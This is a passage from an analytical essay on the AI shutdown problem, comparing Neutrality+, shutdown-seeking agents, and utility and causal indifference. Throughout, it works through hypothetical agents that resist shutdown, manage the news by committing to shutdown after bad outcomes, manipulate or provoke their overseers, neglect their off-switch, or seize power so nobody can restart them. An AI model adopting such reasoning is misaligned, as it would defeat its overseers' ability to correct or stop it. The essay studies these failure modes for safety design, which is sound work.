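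u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … + uₙ(Xₙ).

Here Xᵢ is what lottery X offers if the agent runs for i steps, and uᵢ gives the expected utility of Xᵢ. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

To prove this, Thornley assumes that the agent has transitive preferences and maximises expected utility when comparing lotteries of the same length. He also assumes that if the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it stays indifferent after each is mixed with the same third lottery, at least when the two give each length the same chance. Designers then need an exchange rate between utilities at different lengths. They can set one by making the agent indifferent between two coin flips. One flip gives it either a short life with $1 or a long life with nothing, and the other gives it either a short life with nothing or a long life with $1. A dollar then counts equally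 at both lengths.

The proof works by moving utility between lengths at this rate. The investment is written as (0, 3) and the immediate dollar as (1, 1), with the short life's utility first. The agent prefers (0, 3) to (0, 2.5) by Neutrality. It is indifferent between (0, 2.5) and (1.2, 1.3), as the second option moves 1.2 from the long life to the short one. It prefers (1.2, 1.3) to (1, 1), again by Neutrality. Transitivity then implies that it prefers the investment to the dollar.

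An ordinary expected-utility maximiser weights the utility at each length of life by the probability of that length. Its actions affect those probabilities, so it can gain by changing when it is shut down. Under Neutrality+, the exchange rate sets the weights instead, and the agent's actions can't change them. Designers who want the agent to plan as if a short life were half as likely as a long one can make a dollar in a short life count half as much. Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment. If the risk were small, this person would still make long-term investments, but they would see no point in trying to live longer. The agent doesn't need false beliefs to behave like this, because it can know exactly how to delay its shutdown without caring when shutdown comes.

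Like Neutrality+, causal indifference gives fixed weights to a world where the button is pressed and a world where it isn't. For the robot with three options, Neutrality+ gives 10 for Leave and 8 for each of the others. Unlike causal indifference, Neutrality+ uses ordinary conditional probabilities instead of setting the button's state directly, so the agent can still have a reason to manage the news.

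An agent that doesn't care when it is shut down can be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can work honestly for $1, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it is not shut down early, it makes another $100. Working earns $100 on average and stealing only $3, but the neutral agent steals because that gives it an extra dollar whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down, retrain it to count theft as a loss, and do the same for any other behavior they don't like. But this only helps if they notice the harm and can recover from it.

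Neutral agents can still take care to avoid accidents. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. A robot disabled by a car hasn't received this signal, so its life can count as the same length as one in which it crosses the road safely. The robot can therefore prefer to wait for a gap in the traffic.

### Would an agent keep its incomplete preferences?

Agents with incomplete preferences may be vulnerable to money pumps. Someone with the ice cream preferences described earlier might swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, because they have no preference between the two flavours in either swap. They would end up with a flavour they like less than their first. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to avoid it, and would then care about when it was shut down.

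The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that agents with incomplete preferences choose strictly dominated strategies, which leave them worse off by their own preferences than another available strategy would. Wentworth pictures the agent as a committee of two, one concerned with worlds where somebody presses the shutdown button and the other with worlds where nobody does. The two could agree to cause a press when the first has a lot to gain and prevent one when the second does. This could benefit both without changing the overall chance of a press, but the agent would be tampering with its button.

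In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) disputes the claim about dominated strategies and proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks one that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Someone who planned ahead with this rule could still swap mint with chips for pistachio, but would not then swap the pistachio for plain mint, because they could have kept the mint with chips. The rule never makes the agent choose against its preferences.

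Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. If the agent makes a new plan at each step, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this assumption if the agent reasons backwards from the end. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which it strictly prefers one option to the next.

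The rule might still make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this doesn't happen if the agent knows all its options from the start. They imagine a mule that can't compare hay with water and picks one at random. Once it starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but its choice was still arbitrary.

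Petersen proves limits on trammelling for agents that discover options they had not considered. If an agent discovers only new routes to outcomes it already knew about, it isn't trammelled at all. If it discovers new outcomes, some of its choices may stop being arbitrary. But if the outcomes divide into groups and the agent can compare outcomes only within a group, its choice always stays arbitrary between at least as many outcomes as there are groups. A POST-agent's outcomes are grouped in this way by trajectory length.

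Wentworth replied that designers care about what the agent does, not whether its initial choice was arbitrary. The agent might pick at random between a plan in which the button is pressed and one in which it isn't, and then prevent its operators from changing the outcome. In Wentworth's view, Petersen's rule just moves all the trammelling to the first step. Petersen agreed that the rule alone doesn't make an agent accept shutdown and relied on Thornley's other conditions for that, but had not yet worked out how an agent that met all of them would behave. The theorems show that incomplete preferences don't have to be self-defeating, but they don't settle whether an agent built to the complete design would interfere with its shutdown button.

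Thornley's simpler answer to money pumps is to train the agent to make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because a preference between two options shouldn't depend on what happened earlier. Thornley replies that designers only need to know that such an agent is possible. Thornley also points out that Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences between same-length lotteries, the only kind a competent agent faces once it is in use. The preferential gaps shape these preferences during training, but the agent no longer faces choices that would reveal the gaps.

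However, neutral agents are also vulnerable to a different kind of money pump, because they violate Independence, the principle that a preference between two lotteries should not change when each is mixed with the same third lottery. In an example from Thornley, lottery X gives a 20% chance of a long life worth 6 and otherwise a short life worth 1. Lottery Y gives an 80% chance of a long life worth 5 and otherwise a short life worth 1. The agent prefers X because its long life is worth more and its short life is worth the same. Then a coin flip is added that gives the agent either the lottery it chose or a long life worth only 1. A long life is now worth about 1.8 on average if the agent chose X and 2.8 if it chose Y, because a long life is more likely to have come from the chosen lottery if that lottery was Y. The agent therefore switches to Y.

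Thornley accepts that an agent might change its own preferences to avoid this kind of money pump, and that it might then resist shutdown. But Thornley expects this change to be difficult and to take a lot of resources. Thornley also expects a neutral agent to make the change in the way that uses the fewest resources, which people would probably notice. The theorems don't guarantee any of this.

### Thornley's comparison with utility indifference

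Thornley claims two main advantages over Armstrong's and Holtman's proposals. Agents built on those proposals act as if they will never be shut down, so they have no reason to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command, and they make long-term investments that they will probably never get to use. Holtman's simulated agent, for example, improved its petrol line just before the button press. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ acts only as if it can't affect the chance of shutdown, and it can still treat that chance as high. If its designers have trained it to plan for a 90% chance of early shutdown, the $3 investment is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to it and the immediate dollar is worth 1, so it takes the dollar. A utility-indifferent agent would compare 3 with 1 and invest. But the designers set the neutral agent's probabilities during training. If early shutdown later becomes much more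 likely than they expected, this agent will also make investments it is unlikely to use.

The other advantage of Thornley's proposal is its training method, which gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length and has worked in simple agents. Armstrong and Holtman specify a utility function but don't explain how to train an agent to have it. Thornley's method also lets designers give the agent almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length, provided it doesn't value resisting shutdown for its own sake.

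## Shutdown-seeking goals: making shutdown what the agent wants

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down, whereas Thornley's neutral agent doesn't care when it is shut down. People get work out of the shutdown-seeking agent by withholding shutdown until it does the work. Goldstein and Robinson call this "beneficial goal misalignment", because the agent doesn't share its makers' goals but has to serve those goals to reach its own.

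### The goal and the barrier

Besides the shutdown goal, the design needs what Goldstein and Robinson call an unfriendly environment, which keeps the agent from shutting down until it develops a dangerous ability. To guard against hacking, designers could put the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and open the safe once the agent has completed enough tasks. The agent then does the tasks unless it learns to break the lock, in which case it shuts itself down instead of using its new skill against people. Designers could also put the shutdown procedure on a website if they don't want the agent to go online, or the button outside a locked room if they want a robot to stay inside.

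The robot with three options needs such a barrier. Suppose its utility is 1 if it is shut down and 0 if it isn't, regardless of how its task goes. Its expected utility is then the probability that the button is pressed, which is 0.5 for Leave, 0.1 for Block and 0.9 for Provoke. It therefore chooses Provoke, even though this damages its task.

Now suppose its owners promise to press the button when the task is finished, and give in to provocation only one time in five. The result depends on how hard the task is:

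| | No barrier | Barrier, easy task | Barrier, hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown if the robot works | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance of shutdown if it provokes a press | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| What it does | Provokes | Works | Provokes |

The barrier turns the motive for provocation into a motive for work, but only while work is the likelier way to get shut down.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) develops a version that doesn't have to rely on a promise. The agent's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal, if it can't achieve that, is to do the task. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough for the agent to break out and reach a simple shutdown button just outside. If designers fear manipulation,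 for instance, they could let the agent out of the inner sandbox for solving puzzles about what people are thinking, as long as the puzzles are easier than manipulating a real person.

### Idealised agents that seek death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) had already described agents that seek their own death. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, after which it neither observes nor acts. They prove that an agent that maximises reward treats death like entering a state where its reward is always 0.

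Whether the agent seeks or avoids death therefore depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards can't be negative. If designers subtract enough from every reward to make them all negative, the same agent seeks death at the first opportunity. Subtracting a constant normally doesn't change such an agent's behavior, but here it does because the value of death stays at 0 while the value of everything else falls below it.

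Martin and colleagues suggest making an agent suicidal as a safety mechanism, since it would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They add that such an agent would also be a risk, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

Another of their results poses a problem for the proposal. An agent that has to learn about its environment becomes more confident of surviving each time it survives, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts out thinking two worlds are equally likely, one with a 10% risk of death at each step and one with no risk. After surviving ten steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of only about 26%. It may still believe that something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. An agent that wanted to die would therefore become less confident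 that its current methods would work and have a reason to try new ones.

### Is shutdown easy to specify?

The first benefit Goldstein and Robinson claim is that shutdown is much easier to define than, say, human flourishing. Designers could define it as using less than a certain amount of computing power. They could train the agent in an environment with a shutdown button and give it a large reward for every press. The same goal would suit any job, so designers wouldn't need a new safe goal for each one.

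Even a simple definition leaves awkward cases. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is ordered to shut down halfway through constructing a building. Stopping its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the site could keep parts of the agent running for days. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an agent might learn to value pressing the button itself, and disconnect it so that it could keep pressing without shutting down. They suggest that negative rewards, as in Martin and colleagues' work, might prevent this. But Conitzer warns that if the goal is shutdown rather than pressing the button, the agent may achieve it some other way, such as by blowing up the world. He proposes that the goal be to shut down by pressing the button.

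Training could also go wrong if developers reward progress towards shutdown. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) points out that the agent might then avoid shutting down so it can keep collecting these rewards. The paper describes a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key. A reward function learned from human feedback also rewarded reaching the top of the ladder. Finishing the level would have ended the game, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

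It is also unclear what has to shut down. When Goldstein and Robinson posted a 2023 draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI* on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern asked what shutting "itself" down would mean for a swarm of language-model agents. "Itself" could refer to one run of the model, every copy of its weights, or every modified version. Goldstein and Robinson suggested that an agent with a written memory could count as shut down when it stops adding to that memory. Gwern replied that the agent could make the file read-only and keep its notes somewhere else. Gwern also doubted that a general-purpose model trained to press a button in one environment would learn to seek shutdown everywhere, since it might learn only to press the button there.

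Despite these problems, shutdown may still be easier to specify than human flourishing. But mistakes in the definition matter more here than in the other proposals. If the definition is loose, a utility-indifferent agent may leave something running after the shutdown button is pressed, while a shutdown-seeking agent has a reason to look for the easiest way to satisfy the definition from the moment it starts.

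### Less to gain from power

The second benefit concerns what Goldstein and Robinson call entrenchment. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility and wants at least a thousand paperclips. It may make a million and be 99.999% sure that it has succeeded, but if it never completely rules out failure, it will keep using more resources to become a little surer. Eventually it competes with people for those resources. An agent that wants to be shut down can't do this after it succeeds, because it is off. It also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because an agent that is still thinking hasn't shut down.

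Before it shuts down, an agent that can reach the button has little reason to do anything except press it. But the barrier is meant to keep the button out of reach, and an agent behind it could use money, computing power and influence to get through. Conitzer accepts that such an agent may gather power for as long as it can't shut itself down. He proposes making sure that any agent with a dangerous amount of power can also shut itself down quickly. The second benefit therefore depends on how well designers build the barrier.

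### Shutdown as a warning

The third benefit, which Goldstein and Robinson consider perhaps the biggest, is that the agent reveals a dangerous ability by switching itself off. Developers usually have to look for such abilities in an agent that may want to hide them, whereas this agent wants to shut down, which alerts them. Conitzer adds that the method doesn't depend on people recognising the danger and then being willing to give up a profitable system.

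A shutdown-seeking agent might try to acquire dangerous abilities because they lead to shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson reply that these abilities are useful for most goals, so other agents would want them too, and that this agent would use them only to shut down. Their draft also suggested a conditional goal, to shut down if the agent develops a dangerous ability. An agent that never developed the ability would meet this goal automatically, but it would then have no reason to work in exchange for shutdown.

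The barrier also can't test for an ability the agent needs for its job. An agent that browses the web for its users would find the shutdown procedure immediately. One LessWrong commenter made the same point about agents that can modify themselves, which would become "a very expensive brick".

Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which developers would never create a dangerous AI:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
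2. Developers test an AI between these two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI breaks out and presses the button immediately.
4. Developers then stop building stronger AI.

The proof is that before developers could build a dangerous AI, they would have tested a weaker one that shut itself down, and they would have stopped there. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and offers the theorem mainly to show how much has to go right. The third assumption could fail if a language model's earlier training to complete every objective led it to postpone shutdown until it finished the task. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which argues for external controls on AI agents, objects to the fourth because no engineer can guarantee what developers will do next.

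Conitzer also worries that developers might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until it held an AI that was dangerous in other ways. Goldstein and Robinson's advice makes this more likely, because they conclude that if an agent shuts down before doing any useful work, people need to get better at designing its environment. That is reasonable if the barrier was too weak, but if the agent really had become dangerous, a stronger barrier would prevent the shutdown that was meant to warn people.

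A barrier that works for years creates another problem, because people might come to depend on the agent before it gets past the barrier and shuts itself down. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an agent either solves at once or never solves, which would also limit the time it wastes trying to escape.

### Harm as a way to get shut down

The main objection to shutdown-seeking agents, raised by Soares and colleagues, is that such an agent might deliberately cause harm to get its shutdown button pressed. One commenter on the draft argued that for most of the tasks people want advanced AI to do, failing catastrophically is much easier than succeeding. This means the incentive to cause harm is greatest for the most ambitious tasks. The same commenter saw no reason for the agent to stop at threats, since actual harm makes shutdown more likely.

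Another commenter replied that an agent with any goal that depends on people might threaten them. The first commenter answered with an example of two agents that threaten to blow up a building, one to get $100 for a staple factory and the other to be shut down. The staple-maker has a reason not to make the threat, because people can respond by switching it off, which it doesn't want. The other agent lacks that reason, because switching it off gives it what it asked for.

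In their draft, Goldstein and Robinson argued that manipulation would do no significant harm, because its only result would be the agent's shutdown. In the published article, they take the objection more seriously and give several replies.

Its main reply is that manipulation shows the barrier needs improving, and designers can fail safely and try again. If an agent that is supposed to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself shut down, designers can change its environment so that this is a less effective way to get shut down than doing the job. That reply works for disturbing pictures, but not if the agent has killed people, which one commenter suggested would be the surest way to get it shut down. The agent would then fail Carey and Everitt's condition of caution, because the human would be worse off even after the agent was shut down.

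Goldstein and Robinson also suggest a slow shutdown, in which people first reduce the agent's computing power until it can't speed up the process. If the robot valued a slow shutdown only a quarter as much as a quick one, provocation would be worth 0.05 and the robot would attempt even the hard task. But this works only if the agent prefers to be shut down sooner, because an agent that wanted only to be off eventually would still choose provocation.

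They also argue that critics would have to show that no effective barrier is possible. That is the right standard for rejecting the whole idea, but a developer who wants to use such an agent needs evidence that a particular barrier will hold.

Goldstein and Robinson's last reply treats manipulation as a "safety tax", meaning usefulness that people give up for safety. If the tax is high, some companies will build unsafe AI instead. They suggest that developers could avoid the tax by using shutdown-seeking agents only to test their development process, and then building agents with ordinary goals for public use. They accept that the agents in use would then no longer reveal dangerous abilities by shutting down. Those agents would also have the usual reasons to resist shutdown, so developers would need another way to make them accept it.

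The draft also suggested giving the agent a "happy" shutdown to seek and a "sad" one to avoid. People could then threaten a manipulative agent with the sad shutdown. But this gives the agent a reason to keep people away from the button that triggers the sad shutdown, which recreates the original shutdown problem.

There is also no obvious policy for responding to threats. One commenter proposed that people commit to shutting the agent down whenever it makes a plausible threat, to force developers to build better agents. In the robot's table, this raises the value of provocation from 0.2 to 1, so the robot would never work. If people instead commit to ignoring threats, they have to leave a dangerous agent running. The barrier works best for an agent that has few ways to hurt anyone, such as one that can only produce pictures.

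### Making sure nobody restarts it

An agent that wants to stay off permanently might try to prevent people from restarting it. Several commenters suggested that it could disempower humanity first, or start a nuclear war so that nobody could repair it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might stop such an attempt and keep the agent running, so it would do better to make a reasonable attempt at shutdown immediately. They add that people who noticed the agent trying to disempower them could let it shut down.

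These replies undermine each other. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people restart the agent after a quiet shutdown, so it has a 70% chance of staying off. If a failed takeover means that people keep it running, the agent should attempt one only if it is more than 70% likely to succeed. But if people respond to a failed takeover by shutting the agent down, a failed attempt still leaves it a 70% chance of staying off, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Even if people never shut it down after a failed attempt, the deterrent wouldn't work on an agent that was confident of success.

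Designers could instead aim for temporary shutdown, so that the agent doesn't mind being restarted. Goldstein and Robinson worry that the agent might then set up defences to stop people from permanently disabling it while it was off, especially if it also had another goal. It might also learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down, and try to control both the off-switch and the on-switch. Permanent shutdown is also dangerous if the agent considers all its copies part of itself, since it might destroy a great deal to make sure none survived.

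A shutdown-seeking agent might also leave other agents running after it shuts down. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to build subagents that seek shutdown too, because it would have the same trouble controlling them that people have controlling AI. Gwern objected that nothing in the agent's goal makes it care what other agents do. This objection is convincing because people want safe AI that they can live with, while the agent needs its subagents to behave only until it shuts down.

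### Comparison with utility indifference

Goldstein and Robinson accept the agent's desire to have the shutdown button pressed, which Soares and colleagues tried to remove. They have people manage that desire from outside instead of balancing it against a normal goal. They concede that indifference has the advantage of avoiding manipulation. However, they think their own agent would be considerably easier to train, since developers can reward shutdown directly but would struggle to teach an agent the exact balance that indifference requires.

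The two proposals also fail differently when designers make a mistake. A utility-indifferent agent has a weak incentive to interfere with the button if the compensation is slightly wrong, but a shutdown-seeking agent has a strong incentive to use any gap in the barrier, because shutdown is all it wants.

A shutdown-seeking agent may also resist having its goal changed, because a different goal would make it less likely to shut down. It therefore welcomes being turned off but may not accept other corrections, and Soares and colleagues' idea of corrigibility requires accepting both. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the agent may not be corrigible in this sense, but argue that an agent can be safe without being corrigible.

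## Whether the agent steers the human or neglects the switch

A shutdown-seeking agent wants somebody to press its button, so people have to guard against being provoked into pressing it. Utility indifference, causal indifference and Neutrality+ avoid this problem by leaving the probability of shutdown out of the agent's calculation. But an agent that gains nothing by changing that probability may still mislead people, manage the news, neglect its switch or build machines that nobody can stop, depending on what remains in the calculation.

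### Three objectives that ignore the probability of shutdown

Suppose the agent's life has only two possible lengths, early shutdown if somebody presses the button and late shutdown if nobody does. The three methods then score an action a as follows:

- Utility indifference: E[U_N | no press, a]
- Causal indifference: E[U_N | do(no press), a] + E[U_S | do(press), a]
- Neutrality+: E[U | late shutdown, a] + E[U | early shutdown, a]

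None of these scores contains the probability of a press. They differ in which cases they count and in how they pick them out.

An agent that conditions draws conclusions about earlier events from the state of the button, and an agent that intervenes doesn't.

| | Counts only the unpressed case | Counts both cases |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Utility indifference | Neutrality+ |
| Intervenes | Causal indifference with nearly all the weight on the unpressed case | Causal indifference |

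The lower left entry comes from Taylor, who gives the two cases adjustable weights and notes that an extreme setting produces a variant of utility indifference.

An agent that counts only the unpressed case gains nothing from anything that matters only after a press, such as a working switch. An agent that conditions on whether the switch is pressed can raise its score by changing which futures contain a press, even if it can't improve any of those futures. None of the three scores includes what the human knows, so none discourages manipulation that benefits the agent for some other reason.

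### Manipulation that pays for itself

Carey and Everitt give an example in which both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the human and then obey them. The human is equally likely to want the agent on or off. If the agent leaves them alone, they ask for shutdown exactly when they want it. If it manipulates them, they fail to ask half the time when they want shutdown. The agent's normal reward is 1 for staying on, plus a small bonus γ for manipulating. After a shutdown request, it loses reward for staying on and gets 0 for shutting down.

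A utility-indifferent agent considers only the case without a shutdown request, where manipulating the human scores 1 + γ and not manipulating scores 1. A causally indifferent agent also considers the case with a request, but there it shuts down and gets 0 whether or not it manipulated the human, so its scores are the same as the first agent's. Both agents therefore manipulate the human and then do as the human says.

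| What the human wants | Probability | Does the human ask for shutdown? | Utility for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system on | 1/2 | No | 1.5 |
| The system off, and the manipulation fails | 1/4 | Yes | 0 |
| The system off, and the manipulation works | 1/4 | No | −4 |

The human's expected utility is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 4 = −1/4, compared with 0 if the system had shut down. Carey and Everitt state the −1/4 and the −4, and only 1.5 is consistent with both. The formula beside their diagram gives −1 instead of 1.5. That would lower the expected utility to −3/2, but it would also mean that people who want the system on are better off with it off.

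If the system had left the human alone and obeyed, the human would have expected 0.75. The system gives up that outcome to gain γ, however small γ is. It would manipulate the human even if it had no button, because it isn't trying to avoid shutdown. For example, a chatbot might flatter its user because flattery prolongs conversations, and the user might then become worse at judging when to stop. Indifference removes only one motive for manipulation. Neither agent would manipulate the human if doing so reduced its reward at all.

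A POST-agent would also manipulate the human here. The bonus makes a long trajectory better by γ, and it also makes a short one better if the agent collects it before shutdown. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to take the bonus. In arguing that neutral agents allow shutdown, Thornley assumes that resisting leaves them worse off, but in this example the agent gains the bonus by resisting.

Thornley discusses a similar exception, in which an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. He suggests giving the agent several shutdown mechanisms, so that it is very unlikely to block all of them by accident. But extra buttons don't help if the agent has talked the human out of pressing any of them. Thornley also suggests training the agent to dislike resisting shutdown, even if the aversion is weak and patchy, and this fits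 the case better. An aversion to manipulation worth more than γ would be enough, and it would work equally well for an indifferent agent.

The off-switch agent leaves the human alone because it maximises the human's utility, which doesn't include γ. Manipulating the human would also spoil the evidence the agent relies on. After manipulation, it would hear no shutdown request three-quarters of the time, and in a third of those cases the human would want it off. Staying on without a request would then be worth 2/3 × 1.5 − 1/3 × 4 = −1/3, so the agent would do better to shut down regardless of what the human said. That would be worth 0 in total, compared with 0.75 for leaving the human alone.

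That result depends on manipulation making the human's answers less informative. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, the human wants option 0, 1 or 2, where 0 is shutdown. Manipulation changes the human's answer predictably, and it also benefits the human by 1 whenever the system stays on. An agent that leaves the human alone and obeys achieves 2/3 on average. If the agent knows that manipulated people always name the next option, with 0 following 2, it can work out what they really want and achieve 4/3. It therefore manipulates the human, and when someone who wants option 2 asks for shutdown, it carries out option 2. If an agent believes this but manipulated people actually name the previous option, it misreads every answer and leaves the human worse off than if it hadn't manipulated them.

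### Arranging for shutdown to follow bad news

Soares and colleagues found that utility indifference gives an agent a reason to "manage the news" by arranging to be shut down when an outcome is bad. In their example, the agent gets a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. It can watch the coin toss, or first build a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent only watches, the coin has an even chance of landing heads given that nobody presses the button, so watching is worth 5. If the agent builds the arm, an unpressed button means that the coin landed heads, so building is worth 10. The compensatory reward raises the pressed case to the same value. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but it removes every future with tails from those the agent counts. By this calculation, the agent should be willing to give up almost 5 to build the arm.

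The same reasoning applies to much less likely outcomes. An agent could take a wild gamble and arrange for a button press whenever it loses. If it can't reach the button, it might commit to doing damage after any disappointing result, so that people press the button for it. It also has a reason to remove anything that would cause a press after good news. Soares and colleagues worry that an agent would have an incentive to modify people if it realised they would shut it down after what it considers very good news.

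Giving weight to both cases doesn't solve this if the agent still conditions on whether the button is pressed. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an agent that gives fixed weights of 75% to the unpressed case and 25% to the pressed case, the same structure as Neutrality+. If an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, this agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as if it had reduced the chance of an impact to 25%. Likewise, it could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and then act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

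Thornley accepts that neutral agents manage the news and gives an example with another coin toss. An agent earns $2 before the earliest time at which it might be shut down. If the toss is bad, it earns nothing more and shuts down late. If the toss is good, people will probably shut it down early, but if they don't, it earns another $3. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist the agent's shutdown if the toss is good.

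| | Early shutdown, $2 | Late shutdown after a bad toss, $2 | Late shutdown after a good toss, $5 | Average if shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = 2.5 |
| Build | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 ≈ 3.33 |

With the robot, good tosses account for four-ninths of the agent's long lives instead of one-sixth, so the average long life is worth more, even though no particular life becomes more profitable. A short life is worth $2 either way, so Neutrality requires the agent to build the robot.

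An agent can also treat a long life as evidence about itself. In another of Thornley's examples, allowing shutdown gives an agent one paperclip in a short life and three in a long one. Resisting gives it none in a short life, but it expects ten in a long one because surviving after resisting would suggest that it is powerful. Neutrality+ adds these up to 4 for allowing shutdown and 10 for resisting, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving without resisting would also be encouraging, since it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent continue, and that an agent should become less uncertain about its own power over time. Surviving after very little resistance would also be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a token effort. In Thornley's version of that case, resisting raises its chance of a long life from 0.1 to 0.1001.

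### How serious is the problem for neutral agents?

Thornley expects managing the news to cause little trouble in practice, mainly because the agent has to bind itself in advance. Once the coin has landed, every remaining possible future has the same result, and resisting shutdown would only use up resources to change its timing. A neutral agent that sees a good toss therefore allows shutdown unless it has already built the robot.

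Building the robot also costs money. If it costs $1, a short life is worth $1 and a long life about $2.33. The total is about $3.33, compared with $4.50 for not building, so the agent doesn't build it. Under Neutrality+ and with these numbers, the agent should build the robot only if it costs less than about 42 cents.

The robot bears the cost of building the arm whether its life is short or long, but it gets the benefit only in a long life. This makes Neutrality+ less prone to managing the news than utility indifference is. In Soares and colleagues' example, a utility-indifferent agent builds the arm at any cost below 5. A neutral agent that values early shutdown at 0 and weights short and long lives equally builds it only at a cost below 2.5.

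Thornley adds that a neutral agent would choose the cheapest way to commit itself, even if that made people much more likely to notice and shut it down. Suppose that building the robot secretly costs $1 and carries a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, while building it openly costs 50 cents and carries a 99% chance. The agent would build it openly, because that is at least as good for every length of life. If the cheapest method were secret, Thornley expects that the agent would commit to shutting itself down after all but the very best news, so it would gain little by also resisting shutdown after the best news.

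These replies depend on how many resources a commitment takes. Building a mechanical arm takes time and materials, but an agent that writes software might need almost no resources to schedule a program that acts on the news. Thornley calls the commitment to shut down after most news fairly benign, and it is much safer than resisting shutdown. But an agent that shut itself down after nearly every result would be of little use, and it would break the rule against causing shutdown.

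### What intervention puts in its place

Causal indifference removes the motive to build the arm. When the agent imagines something from outside holding the button up, the coin still has an even chance of landing heads, with or without the arm. Watching is worth 5, and building the arm is worth 5 minus the utility lost in making it, so the agent just watches. Soares and colleagues had suggested that such counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem. They compared managing the news to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for. But Thornley points out that an agent that judges actions only by their effects can still manage the news if it conditions on the length of its life.

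Arbital describes an earlier attempted solution that kept conditioning but required the weights to match the real probability of a press. In the asteroid example, this may leave the agent with no stable choice. If it starts with a 10% chance of a press and commits to pressing the button when the asteroid hits, the chance of a press becomes 99%. With that weight, a different commitment looks better, and adopting it changes the probability again.

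In Taylor's model of causal indifference, a hidden three-sided die determines how the button behaves. There is a tiny probability that the button stays up even if someone pushes it, and an equal probability that it is forced down. Otherwise people control the button as usual, but the agent gives those cases no weight. The agent has no reason to touch the button, but it does have a reason to gather resources and put off important decisions until it learns whether somebody has pressed it.

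Ignoring the ordinary cases makes the agent take bad bets. Suppose people push the button half the time and the button nearly always works. Someone offers the agent a bet that wins 3 if people push and the button stays up, and loses 1 otherwise. When the agent imagines the button held up, it still gives people an even chance of pushing, so it values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 and accepts, even though it will almost always lose.

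Taylor's other problem, that people may turn to bombs if the button sticks, again gives the agent a motive to manipulate them. Suppose the task is worth 10, people try to press the button half the time, and a stuck button leads them to destroy the agent 80% of the time. With the button held up, the agent expects 10 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 6. It would give up almost 4 to make people unwilling to use bombs, for instance by psychological manipulation. A utility-indifferent agent has no such motive if the button is reliable, because it infers from an unpressed button that nobody wanted to stop it. Intervention removes the incentive to manage the news by cutting the link between people's wishes and the button, but without that link the agent can't infer from an unpressed button that people are probably content.

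### Looking after the switch

Suppose the switch fails 5% of the time because of a fault, and repairing it reduces the agent's utility by 0.1. The task is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the designers have set the shutdown utility at −100 if the agent keeps running after a press. If someone presses the button, the expected penalty for leaving the fault is therefore 5.

A utility-indifferent agent doesn't repair the switch. A repair would reduce the value of its task from 10 to 9.9 if the switch isn't pressed, and the agent counts only that case. The penalty in the shutdown utility has no effect because the compensatory reward cancels it. Without a repair, the agent expects −5 from the shutdown utility after a press, and the compensation is 10 − (−5) = 15, so the total is still 10. Soares and colleagues prove that no penalty is large enough to make the agent accept even the smallest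 loss on its task. According to Arbital, it follows that an agent that can rewrite its own code will have no reason to keep its shutdown function.

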